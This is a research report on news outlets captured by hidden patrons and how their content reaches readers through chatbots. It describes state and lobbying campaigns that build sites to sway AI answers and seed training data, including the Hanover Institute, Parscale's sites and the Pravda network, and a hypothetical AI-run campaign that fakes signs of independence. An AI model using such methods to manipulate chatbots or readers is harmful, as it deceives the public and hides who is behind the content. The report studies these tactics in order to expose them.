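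Johnston's Acutus article does not mention asking Novus, Hynes, Targeted Victory or Leading the Future for comment. That was a serious omission in a story about a site that mistreated the people it covered, and Leading the Future's later statement shows that asking might have produced useful information. Model Republic's later work was better in this respect. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, reports that the marketing company at the centre of the story declined to comment and that three publications did not respond. It also links to the data behind its findings.

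Corrections are harder to judge from outside. A commenter under Johnston's article complained that Acutus had never corrected errors about PauseAI after being told of them, but gave no details. Restoration News answered CJR's detailed questions with a post attacking the researchers and their funding, and called the main American code of journalistic ethics "the most meaningless document ever produced". Johnston has a smaller inconsistency to fix, because his headline says that the super PAC "appears to be funding" Acutus, while the article's web address contains "using it". Leading the Future's reply supports the second wording better, but the Substack version does not mention that reply.

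Naming funders lets readers decide how much to discount a story, but Acutus named none. Restoration News names its parent organisation, but American nonprofits don't have to list individual donors, so the public knows about Uihlein mainly through his support for the political committee. A commenter on Johnston's article made a similar complaint about Model Republic, which did not name an author on its About page or say in the article who paid for its work.

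An investigation funded by interested donors can still be accurate. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes how nonprofits, including the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, support a centre that places early-career technology reporters in major newsrooms. Readers of those reporters' work on AI companies could reasonably want to know this. The funding alone doesn't show whether the reporters hold companies and AI safety groups to the same standard, so the next step would be to check their stories.

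Investigating targets on more than one side is a good sign only if those sides have opposing interests in the issue. Acutus criticised both Democratic and Republican states for regulating AI, so it looked balanced between the parties while always taking the same position on regulation. A specialist outlet may have good reasons to investigate mostly one industry. Whether an outlet would publish a finding that hurt its own cause is more revealing than its choice of targets. Restoration News has promised its donors that it will not publish such findings.

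The evidence for Model Republic's independence is mixed. In its investigation of influencers, it reports that some of the paid campaigns attacked OpenAI as "woke", which makes it harder to describe them as an industry acting together. It also counts three promoted articles that favoured caution about AI. But its main subjects are usually people who help AI or chip companies, as in *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*. An equally thorough investigation of how an AI safety group spends its money would be stronger evidence of independence.

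A more careful AI-run campaign could easily pass several of these tests. Its agents could send polite requests for comment, print the answers in full, correct small errors within the hour and criticise their principal's allies on subjects the principal didn't care about. It would be much harder to fake a document that readers can get directly from a court, or a funder who confirms the payment when a reporter calls.

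## How captured coverage reaches people through search and chatbots

Acutus had almost no human readers, but a captor could still use such a site to influence the public. A chatbot or an AI-written search summary can retrieve an article and restate its contents with a small link to the source. People who read only the answer miss clues on the site that might have made them suspicious, such as the absence of named editors.

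The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 54% of people across six countries had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the previous week. A third said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Carragher and Kathleen Carley cite an estimate that users follow about one in twenty of the links in AI answers. This is compatible with the survey results because one answer can contain many links.

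### From a web page to an answer

An article usually reaches a chatbot's users in four steps:

1. A crawler, which is a program that copies web pages, visits the site. The publisher can list the crawlers it wants to keep out in a file called robots.txt, which the major AI companies say they respect.
2. The AI company or a search engine adds the page to an index.
3. When someone asks a question, the system searches the index for matching pages and may fetch fresh copies.
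4. The model reads some of those pages, writes an answer and cites some of them.

Text can also enter a model through training, and the model may then repeat a claim without citing a source. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) explains that this is harder to fix because a company can block an unreliable site from its search results, but removing what a model has already learned requires expensive retraining. Some AI companies run separate crawlers for training, search and live retrieval. According to the consultancy FT Strategies, publishers tend to allow the search crawlers, block the training crawlers and be more selective about those that feed AI answers.

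Acutus's website included files meant for AI systems. Johnston found that its robots.txt file gave specific AI crawlers liberal permissions, and that the site carried a file in an outdated format for connecting to ChatGPT. It also had an llms.txt file, which describes a site to AI systems in plain text. In that file, Acutus described itself as "independent journalism" and promised a "strict zero-hallucination editorial standard". This is an odd promise to make about human reporters, since "hallucination" usually refers to errors made by AI.

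Llms.txt files may achieve little. The website company Wix saw AI crawlers' visits to its llms.txt files fall sharply after an early spike, and Johnston does not report that any chatbot cited Acutus. Allowing crawlers to access pages probably matters more, because a system that follows robots.txt will not retrieve a page the publisher has blocked it from.

### A think tank written for chatbots

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which began publishing in August 2026, looks like an American research organisation. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that an advertising firm called Piro runs it and that the Israeli government pays for it. The institute published more than 100 articles in less than a month, all without bylines. It is not a news outlet, but a captured outlet could use the same methods.

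Each headline is a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?" The articles have footnotes, statistics and a neutral tone. An analyst at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, told Responsible Statecraft for its article *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* that language models favour these features. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the articles through an AI detector, which classified 11 as AI-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence. Piro also sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", which maps the pages that AI models read and scores each by its influence on their answers.

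Some of the Hanover Institute's articles present original research. *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) examined the wording of popular videos about the war and, according to Responsible Statecraft, found contested claims in 19 of them, most of which aligned with the Palestinian narrative. A chatbot asked about bias in such videos might find few other studies to cite. The institute does not always repeat its sponsor's position. One report describes foreign funding of universities as a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, though Israel's prime minister has promoted it.

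Piro has registered as a foreign agent. Its filings with the US Justice Department include copies of the articles, as well as invoices for $900,000 and $100,000 from Havas Media, an advertising group that works for Israel. A careful visitor could learn who the sponsor is from a notice at the foot of each page, but someone reading a chatbot's summary would not see the notice unless the chatbot mentioned it. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* reports that the institute used to say it had no external funding, and now maintains that this was true at the time. That is hard to reconcile with the $900,000 invoice, which is dated 30 April. Piro's co-founder told Politico that the firm's work puts accurate, sourced facts on the public record and counters misinformation about Israel.

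404 Media and Responsible Statecraft provide good evidence of the institute's purpose, but neither tested whether chatbots cite it. More evidence exists about a related campaign by Brad Parscale, who once managed Donald Trump's election campaign. His firm has a $46.5 million contract with Israel. The contract, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, requires websites that deliver "framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed the work and defended it as transparent. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that his team simulated which content AI platforms would be most likely to show, then built nine sites to match the platforms' criteria.

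Most of these sites average a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site News. But when its reporters asked the chatbot Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites as its top source. This shows that a chatbot can give prominence to a site with almost no readers, though Perplexity might have given the same answer from other sources. The company could test whether the site changed the answer by asking the question many times with the site available and many times with it blocked.

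Other campaigns use invented or dubious institutes to impress people directly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts it linked to a pro-Russian operation. The accounts had been used to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a think tank with misattributed academic research.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a much larger attempt to reach chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), investigators counted more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. No human audience could read that much, which is one reason to think the articles are meant for machines.

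Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

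The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. The study criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, for not publishing all of them, and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. In the study's own test, 14 of the 34 Pravda citations came in answers to questions NewsGuard had used, and the other 20 in answers to questions about details found only in Pravda stories. The three questions about widely debunked claims led to no Pravda citations.

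The study attributes these citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search turns up unreliable ones. It treats data voids as an alternative explanation to deliberate manipulation, but both can happen at once. Anyone who invents a story creates a data void, because nobody else has written about it. The low figures are therefore reassuring about major events that many newsrooms cover, but less so about a local planning dispute that only a captured outlet reports.

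Tests with broader definitions produce higher numbers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, asked three chatbots about 180 questions on international conflicts and found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers (FDD, 2026). But its definition includes Al Jazeera, and citing a state-funded broadcaster is very different from repeating a falsehood. In an informal retest reported in a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the claims NewsGuard had used and provided links to fact-checkers.

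Chatbots may have become more exposed to data voids as they gained live search. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its test questions in August 2024 and none a year later, while the share of answers repeating false information almost doubled, to 35%. These percentages depend on NewsGuard's choice of questions, but fewer refusals could plausibly lead to more false answers, because a chatbot that never declines must use whatever sources it finds. These tests used chatbots from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

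There is less evidence about training. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks this will almost certainly skew future models' answers about Russian foreign policy, but its experiments suggest that the effect is hard to predict. Given the opening sentence of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT, an older Meta model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab could not test the Pravda network this way because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed.

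Developers can also filter their training data. The team behind TildeOpen, a European language model, excluded the Pravda network's domains. Filtering works best against sites that somebody has already identified, so it would not catch a captured outlet that still had a good reputation.

### How concentrated are AI citations?

Carragher and Carley tested whether AI systems cite news outlets in proportion to their readership, which would leave the balance of the news market roughly unchanged. They took ownership records for their 9,761 outlets from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, added estimates of web traffic, and calculated how concentrated the news market was in 77 countries. They then compared traffic with citations by seven AI systems.

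Their measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition regulators use to assess mergers. It is the sum of the squares of each owner's percentage share of the market. If three owners have 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's news traffic, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Three equal owners would score about 3,333, and a single owner would score 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal owners that would produce the same score, about 2.6 in this example. If an AI system gave the same three owners 70%, 20% and 10% of its citations, the index for citations would be 5,400, or 1.42 times the index for traffic.

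The table shows the ratios that Carragher and Carley found for five systems, using citation counts from Ahrefs, a company that sells search data. Each ratio is the median across countries.

| System | Citations compared with traffic, by outlet | Citations compared with traffic, by owner | Countries where citations were more concentrated, by outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 times | 1.79 times | 65 of 76 |
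| Copilot | 1.60 times | 1.33 times | 59 of 76 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 times | 1.34 times | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 times | 1.33 times | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 times | 1.11 times | 51 of 76 |

A smaller test using real users' questions, which also included Perplexity and GPT-4o, gave similar results for fewer countries. Some of this concentration may be unavoidable, because an AI answer cites only a few sources. But the large difference between Gemini and Grok suggests that each system's design also affects it.

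Popularity only partly explains which outlets AI systems cite. The most-cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The systems also agree with one another more than popularity can explain. The typical correlation between two systems' rankings of outlets was 0.65, where 1 means the rankings are identical. It would have been about 0.26 if popularity were the only thing they had in common. A reader who checks one chatbot's answer against another's is therefore getting a less independent second opinion than it might seem.

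### State media and pressure from owners

Carragher and Carley also found that AI systems did not favour state-controlled outlets when questions were mostly in English. But when people asked in their own country's language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with a similar share of traffic. State-controlled outlets received about as many citations as their traffic would predict (1.01 times), while commercial outlets received fewer (0.61 times).

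This result depends heavily on Russia and China, which account for 1,726 of the 2,961 citations. In Russia, state-controlled outlets received fewer citations than their traffic would predict, but commercial outlets received fewer still. In Hungary, none of the 55 citations went to a state-controlled outlet. When Carragher and Carley gave each country equal weight, they found no statistically significant preference for state media relative to its traffic. The result is good evidence of a problem in Chinese and probably in Russian, but not of a general preference for state media.

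The cause is also uncertain. State media may dominate the text the models learned from, or governments may leave their outlets open to crawlers while commercial publishers block them to protect revenue. Comparing the robots.txt files of state and commercial outlets would help to test the second explanation.

Across 55 countries, journalists also reported more influence from owners where ownership was more concentrated, with a correlation of 0.32. The association remained after Carragher and Carley controlled for national income, internet use and population. It disappeared when they measured concentration by outlet instead of by owner, which is a good reason to collect ownership data. But the correlation doesn't establish that concentration causes the influence, since a government that helps its allies buy up the press might be responsible for both.

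Carragher and Carley estimate that Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026 raised American media concentration by 9.9%. If all search traffic passed through Google's AI Overviews and readers followed the citations, concentration would rise by 33.3%. This scenario is extreme, since few users click on citations.

The data have other weaknesses. Ahrefs does not publish its questions, which are mostly in English and weighted towards the United States. Ownership labels cover 70.1% of news traffic but only 28.8% of news sites. The labels come from Wikipedia and Wikidata, which are unlikely to list a site as obscure as Acutus. The results therefore describe how AI systems choose among established outlets. A study of new or fake outlets would have to count every site that the systems cite.

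### How often chatbots cite AI-written pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected the 26,266 different web pages that the four systems cited. They could extract text from 19,154 of these pages, and the detection program Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

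The true figure may be higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, and it missed 31.4% of them. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-generated. However, people may have written some of the 105 articles, in which case Pangram's true miss rate would be lower.

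An AI-written page is not necessarily wrong or captured. But the finding shows that chatbots do not reliably filter out such pages, so a captor can produce them cheaply and still hope for citations. Readers would get little warning, since none of the 200 Pangram-flagged pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos checked disclosed the use of AI.

The cited pages came from 7,675 sites. The 25 most-cited sites, which included Wikipedia and several government sites but very few news outlets, received 23.8% of all citations. The four systems cited 59.1% of the sites only once. Almost all the AI-written pages came from outside the top 25. Chatbots can therefore concentrate their news citations on a few known outlets while citing thousands of obscure sites.

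### New fakes and established names

The Pravda citations suggest that a captor with a new site would do best to target questions that few others have answered. On a popular subject, it would compete with outlets that AI systems already favour. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) examined the visits that five AI platforms sent to 8,082 news and media sites. In 2025 the largest fifth of sites received roughly 95% of these visits. On an index of how concentrated the visits were, the platforms ranged from 166 for Grok to 475 for Perplexity, compared with 57 for ordinary search. Ordinary search's score is equivalent to visits spread evenly over about 175 sites, and Perplexity's to visits spread evenly over about 21.

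This concentration has benefits for readers. Zhou and colleagues found that sites reached through AI platforms scored 13 to 33% better for factual reliability than sites reached through search engines. Because AI platforms favour large, well-rated sites, they probably keep many fake ones out of their answers on major subjects.

But the same preference rewards anyone who buys an established news outlet. The buyer gets its old articles, its reputation and its links from other sites, and an AI system may continue to treat it as reliable after the new owner changes the coverage. Ownership records lag behind sales. When Carragher and Carley compared their ownership labels with a directory of American newspapers, 73.5% matched. Agreement rose to 93.6% when they also accepted the previous owner, so about a fifth of the labels were one sale out of date.

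A captor could gain a further advantage by admitting every crawler. Zhou and colleagues found that the publishers that block AI crawlers tend to be the largest and most reliable. Blocking Perplexity's crawler cut a publisher's visits from Perplexity by 46 to 48%, and the lost visits went mainly to sites of similar size that remained open. Ordinary publishers may block crawlers because AI answers reduce their revenue, but a government, a company or, hypothetically, an AI agent that owns an outlet for influence doesn't have that reason. As reliable competitors block crawlers, a captured outlet that stays open could receive more of the citations without improving its journalism.

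AI companies would also find an established title harder to exclude than a fake one. Users would lose very little if AI companies blocked the Hanover Institute. But a captured newspaper may mislead readers only on the few stories that affect its owner. Blocking the whole site would remove a useful source, and leaving it in would let those stories benefit from the reputation of the rest.

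## How readers judge whether a source is independent

People who visit an outlet's own site have more to judge it by than people who read a chatbot's summary, because they can see its name, design and bylines. But few can see who funds it, so they judge its independence by features that a captor can copy or buy.

Many people already distrust the news in general. *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026), the Global Investigative Journalism Network's summary of a yearly Reuters Institute survey, reports that fewer than four in ten respondents trust the news they see. But distrusting every outlet equally doesn't help readers tell a captured outlet from an independent one.

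### The cues readers use

In experiments that let people choose their news, they were far less willing to pick an outlet they did not know. But an unknown outlet's story could still change the opinions of those who read it. Unfamiliarity therefore protects people mainly by keeping them from choosing the outlet, so it helps little once a search engine or a friend has shown them the article.

Survey experiments have found that people trust an unfamiliar outlet more when its name refers to a place. When people rated real sources that covered their own community, they trusted some unreliable ones with a local focus more than more reliable ones without it. But imitating a newspaper can be less effective than imitating a website. In a 2023 experiment, readers saw the same headline attributed to a fake local newspaper, a fake local website or a real television station. They found the fake newspaper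 less credible than the station but the fake website just as credible as the station, perhaps because people know which newspapers their town has and don't expect to know every website.

The writing is a poor guide to whether a source is independent. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) asked people how much they trusted fake articles about climate change, gender and vaccines, some written by AI and some by humans. Overall, they trusted both kinds equally, but they trusted anti-vaccine articles more when AI had written them. A captor can therefore make a news organisation sound like a serious newspaper without hiring good writers.

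Readers also rely on the person who shared the story. In 2017 the Media Insight Project, an American research partnership, showed people an article in a simulated social media feed, varying which public figure had shared it and whether it came from the Associated Press or an invented site. Readers' trust in the person who shared the article affected their opinion of it more than whether the source was real. Lepird (2024), a thesis on pink slime sites, notes that their partisan articles spread through Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, where an acquaintance often appears to approve of the link. The Harvard professor who recommended his Acutus interview on LinkedIn gave that site the same apparent approval.

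People find news more believable when it matches their views, so they are more likely to believe a captured outlet that shares their politics and slants only a few stories.

### What fact-checkers do

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The historians and students tended to read down the page, looking for signs of quality in the site itself, and often trusted features that are easy to manipulate, such as an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers spent much less time on the page, skimming it before they opened new browser tabs and searched for what other people had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading.

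In one task, participants compared the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US pediatricians, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller conservative group that broke away from it. Both sites looked professional. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, while most of the students chose the College. In another task, closer to the problem of capture, participants had to find out who had financed a California lawsuit, and the fact-checkers quickly found credible answers, according to The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility*.

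Readers who leave a page to check its source also need to search well. Stanford News (2017) reports that some historians and students searched elsewhere but left out the quotation marks needed to find an exact phrase, or clicked on the top result without realising that site owners work to influence the ranking. Fact-checkers looked through the results before choosing one.

The study is small, and fact-checkers differ from students in more than technique, so it cannot show how much lateral reading would help an ordinary reader. Studies of teaching are better evidence. For a 2021 paper also called *Lateral reading*, Breakstone and colleagues added lessons on fact-checkers' methods to an online college nutrition course. Students read laterally more often afterwards, though practice with the test could explain some of the improvement. A 2022 field study by Wineburg and colleagues had a comparison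 group. In one city's high schools, 271 students who received six lessons in their government classes improved more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes.

The students in these tests evaluated a source because they were asked to. A reader at home first has to decide that an article is worth checking, and articles from a familiar newspaper seldom seem worth checking.

Lateral reading also depends on someone having published the relevant information. Before April 2026, a search for Acutus would have turned up almost nothing beyond its own site, which should have worried a careful reader. A search for a respected title that had been sold without publicity would turn up years of praise earned under the previous owner. Lateral reading would therefore work better against a new fake than against a purchase like the one Brown Brothers made, at least until a reporter wrote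 about the sale.

### Real local papers and pink slime sites

Harvey's *Pink slime alert* describes an experiment by Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, that tested whether people could distinguish real local news sites from algorithmically produced imitations with names like North Boston News. Participants saw both kinds of site, and some first received a tip sheet with advice to check bylines and look for information about the site. Among those without the tip sheet, 46% preferred the algorithmic site, compared with 41% of those who received it, even though they had used the recommended cues.

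Harvey doesn't give the number of participants, and a study would need about 750 in each group to distinguish a five-point difference from chance. Participants who preferred a site didn't necessarily believe that it was an independent newspaper, since some may have recognised the imitation and liked it anyway. Harvey suggests that convenience, familiarity and agreement with readers' beliefs often outweigh authenticity, and that pink slime sites may be more pleasant to read because they don't need intrusive advertising. If so, a captor who can afford to lose money has an advantage over a real local paper, which has to sell advertising.

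Checking the facts would not expose many pink slime sites. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025) ran pink slime articles through three programs trained to detect fake news. All three programs missed the same 60% of the articles, and only 7% were flagged by all three. Their accuracy in separating pink slime from genuine local news was between 51% and 56%, little better than guessing. This is partly a weakness of the programs, but the sites also publish real syndicated news and automated reports based on accurate data. Their partisan purpose shows in how they frame some stories. A reader who checked a site's report on the town budget and found it correct would have learned very little about whose interests the site served.

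### Learning who owns or pays

The obvious remedy is to tell readers who owns or runs an outlet. The most relevant experiments concern foreign broadcasters and sponsored articles, so they are indirect evidence of how readers respond to learning who owns a newspaper.

In *Questioning More* (2021), the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter showed Americans material from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The material raised support for the United States withdrawing from its role as a cooperative global leader by 10 to 20 percentage points. The effect persisted when they told participants that the Russian government finances RT, which suggests that people can know who paid for a message and still find it persuasive.

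Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross had a more encouraging result in 2020 with labels that identified RT as state-funded, shown next to a video containing election misinformation. The labels reduced the video's influence, but only when they were prominent enough for viewers to notice. The two studies' results may also differ partly because readers discount a doubtful factual claim more readily than an argument about foreign policy.

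Few people notice a discreet disclosure. In a 2016 experiment on sponsored articles, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans found that only 17 of 242 participants, or 7%, recognised the article as advertising. Those who did generally judged it more harshly. If noticing a sponsor lowered a reader's trust by two points on a ten-point scale, and 7% of readers noticed, average trust would fall by only 0.14 points. A line at the foot of the page can therefore satisfy a disclosure rule with little effect on readers' trust.

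The effect of a disclosure may fade even when readers notice it. In a 1951 study, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The students seemed to have remembered the argument but stopped connecting it with its source. Hovland and Herbert Kelman then found that reminding people of the source brought the difference back. Later experiments have produced this "sleeper effect" only under some conditions, and more reliably when people learn about the source after reading the message. Readers usually learn about it in that order when a reporter exposes an outlet's owner months after the articles appeared.

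Information about an outlet's motives can also be false. PsyPost describes a survey experiment with 3,653 participants, which found that local news outlets are vulnerable to politicians' attacks despite people's ties to them. Whoever controls a captured outlet could exploit this vulnerability by falsely accusing honest rivals of having a hidden owner. Readers need a way to check such accusations, as well as a warning that owners matter.

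Readers could use independent ratings instead of judging each source themselves. NewsGuard rates news sites and displays its ratings next to links in search results and social media feeds. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (Kevin Aslett and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of these ratings in the United States in 2020. The researchers surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing records for 968 of them. After three weeks, the ratings had made no detectable difference on average to how much news people read from unreliable sites, and they had not reduced belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The ratings may have improved the news diet of the heaviest readers of unreliable sites, but the evidence was only suggestive.

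Most people rarely visit unreliable sites, so the ratings had little to improve. The trial therefore doesn't rule out larger benefits for people who come across a captured site. But a rating's accuracy depends on the rater's information. NewsGuard considers whether a site discloses its ownership, so a site that named a plausible nominee as its owner might get credit for disclosure.

### What AI labels change

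Labels that describe how an article was made are becoming common. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 24% of people surveyed across nine countries had seen a label in the previous week identifying content as made with AI. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the best-known experiments on such labels, testing them on headlines with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain.

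Altay and Gilardi found that labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people think it was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. People did not take the label to mean "false", and its effect was about a third as large as that of labelling the headline false. Readers assumed that an AI had written the whole text without supervision. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, also notes this in its review of the research.

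*"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, by Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon, reports an experiment in which American readers saw actual AI-generated articles. Labelling the articles as AI-generated lowered trust in the outlet by roughly half a point on an 11-point scale, although readers did not judge the articles themselves less accurate or less fair. The loss was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism. Listing an article's sources largely removed the loss. Listing sources is sensible for an honest newsroom, but a captor can also list real sources and leave out the inconvenient ones.

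Other trials have found smaller or different effects:

| Study | Participants | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement* (2024) | 599 people in Switzerland | Readers rated AI-written and human-written articles equally, and were more willing to go on reading once told about the AI |
| *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) | 3,861 British adults | The label lowered perceived accuracy but did not change support for the policy in the article |
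| *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) | 40 people recruited at a research institute | Detailed disclosures lowered trust, while one-line disclosures did not |

Participants in the Swiss study, *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, learned about the AI only after rating the articles. Curiosity may explain their extra willingness to read on, since they were no more willing to read AI-generated news in future.

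The British trial, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, has the strongest sample, because the researchers drew it at random from the population instead of relying on volunteers. It is also the most useful for thinking about capture, because a captor who publishes an article about a bill wants to change what people think of the bill. The AI label made readers doubt the article but did not change their support for the policy it described. The trial tested only one article about one policy, but it suggests that a captor could label its articles honestly, lose some credibility and still have much the same influence.

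*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* is too small to settle how detailed a disclosure should be. Its breakdown of participants' news habits covers only 34 people, two fewer than its own calculation called for. It did find that readers checked an article's sources more often when they saw a disclosure, a benefit the larger trials did not look for. A label that prompts this checking might help readers even if it contains no information about the owner.

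Labels can also affect articles that don't carry them. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. If AI labels work the same way, readers may trust an unlabelled article by a human lobbyist more than they otherwise would.

People surveyed about AI-made news in general are wary of it. For *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries in August and September. Only 12% said they were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 19% for AI-made news with some human oversight and 67% for news made by people. Respondents expected AI to make news cheaper to produce, but also less transparent and less trustworthy.

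This wariness has not stopped people using AI. In the same survey, 72% of those who get news from AI systems said they trusted the answers, and 64% of AI users gave speed or ease as a reason for using it. People who choose to use a product will naturally trust it more than the public does. Still, someone who dislikes the idea of AI-made news may read an unlabelled AI article without hesitation, so the 12% figure is a weak guide to how many readers an AI-run newsroom could attract.

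### Whether a machine seems less biased

Labelling a newsroom as AI-run might increase readers' trust if they think machines are unbiased. In experiments published in 2018 by the communication researcher T. Franklin Waddell, readers found news less credible when the byline credited a robot. His 2019 paper, *Can an Algorithm Reduce the Perceived Bias of News?*, found that crediting an algorithm could reduce the bias readers perceived, but that it also seemed less human to them, which lowered the story's credibility.

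Waddell's participants had little experience of chatbots and may have imagined simple software that turned match results into sentences. Readers in 2026 have heard a lot about AI systems making things up and about the politics of the companies that build them. The newer trials are consistent with part of his finding, since Toff and Simon's readers did not think the labelled articles were less fair. But these studies are not good evidence that today's readers see AI-run outlets as neutral.

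Whether readers see AI as impartial probably depends on the subject. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the Reuters Institute survey found especially strong discomfort with AI in commentary and opinion. Readers may accept software as an impartial source of election results but object to its opinions about the winner. A captor could exploit this by avoiding opinion pieces and influencing which facts the agents select, since readers are less likely to suspect bias in factual reporting.

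Software's training and its publisher's instructions can slant what it writes. The intuition that a machine is neutral still has some basis, because software has no friends in government and cannot accept a job from an advertiser.

### How a text was made and whose interest it serves

An AI label shows how a text was made, but an outlet's independence depends on whose interest the text serves. A reader who judged independence by the label would wrongly choose Restoration News, which employs human writers and campaigns for its donors' cause, over Tucson Daily Brief, which uses AI to publish routine local items and has no known patron.

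Suppose 40 of 100 news sites use AI to write their articles and 60 use people, and one in ten of each kind is captured by a hidden patron. A reader who avoids every site with an AI label avoids four captured sites but also loses 36 independent ones, and six of the remaining 60 sites are captured. The label would be useful if captured sites were much more likely than independent ones to use AI. They may be, since AI makes imitation newspapers cheap to produce, but honest publishers can also save money by using AI.

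When the wording is clear, readers can distinguish information about how an article was made from information about the interests behind it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* recounts research on labels in which people correctly understood "AI generated" as a description of how something was made, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. A label such as "paid for by a company that opposes this bill" would give readers the information about interests that "AI-generated" leaves out, and would work equally well on an article written by a person.

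### An experiment with an AI owner

There may not yet be any tests of how readers respond to an outlet they believe an AI owns. The published experiments vary the writer instead. For example, *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) compared how people evaluate news attributed to AI and to human journalists. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an article at once to measure the effect of each. Researchers could use the same design to measure the separate effects of the writer, the owner and the owner's interests.

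Participants would read two articles from an invented local news site. One would cover a bill to regulate AI and omit the best argument for it. The other would be a fair report on a school budget. Before reading, each participant would see a short description of the site, which would vary at random in three ways:

| Feature | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Staff reporters | AI agents |
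| Owner | A named person | An AI agent acting through a company |
| Owner's stake in the bill | None | The bill could close the owner's main business |

This gives eight descriptions, and another group would see no description. The researchers would ask how fair each article seemed, how much participants trusted the site and whether they supported the bill. They would also offer a link to more information about the owner and record who opened it, because behaviour is better evidence of suspicion than survey answers.

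The school budget article would show whether readers use the information well. Readers who understood the owner's conflict of interest would become more doubtful of the article about the bill but not of the one about the school. Readers who distrusted both articles whenever an AI owned the site would be reacting to the AI and ignoring the conflict. If readers worried less about a stake in the bill when the owner was an AI than when it was a person, the AI owner would be benefiting from a reputation for neutrality.

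That last comparison needs a large sample. By the usual statistical standards, about 800 participants across the eight groups would be enough to detect a modest effect of the owner's stake, a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of that size between the effects for AI and human owners would take about 3,100. The researchers should also question everyone again after four weeks, and remind half of them who owned the site. If a quarter dropped out in the meantime, the study would need to start with about 4,200.

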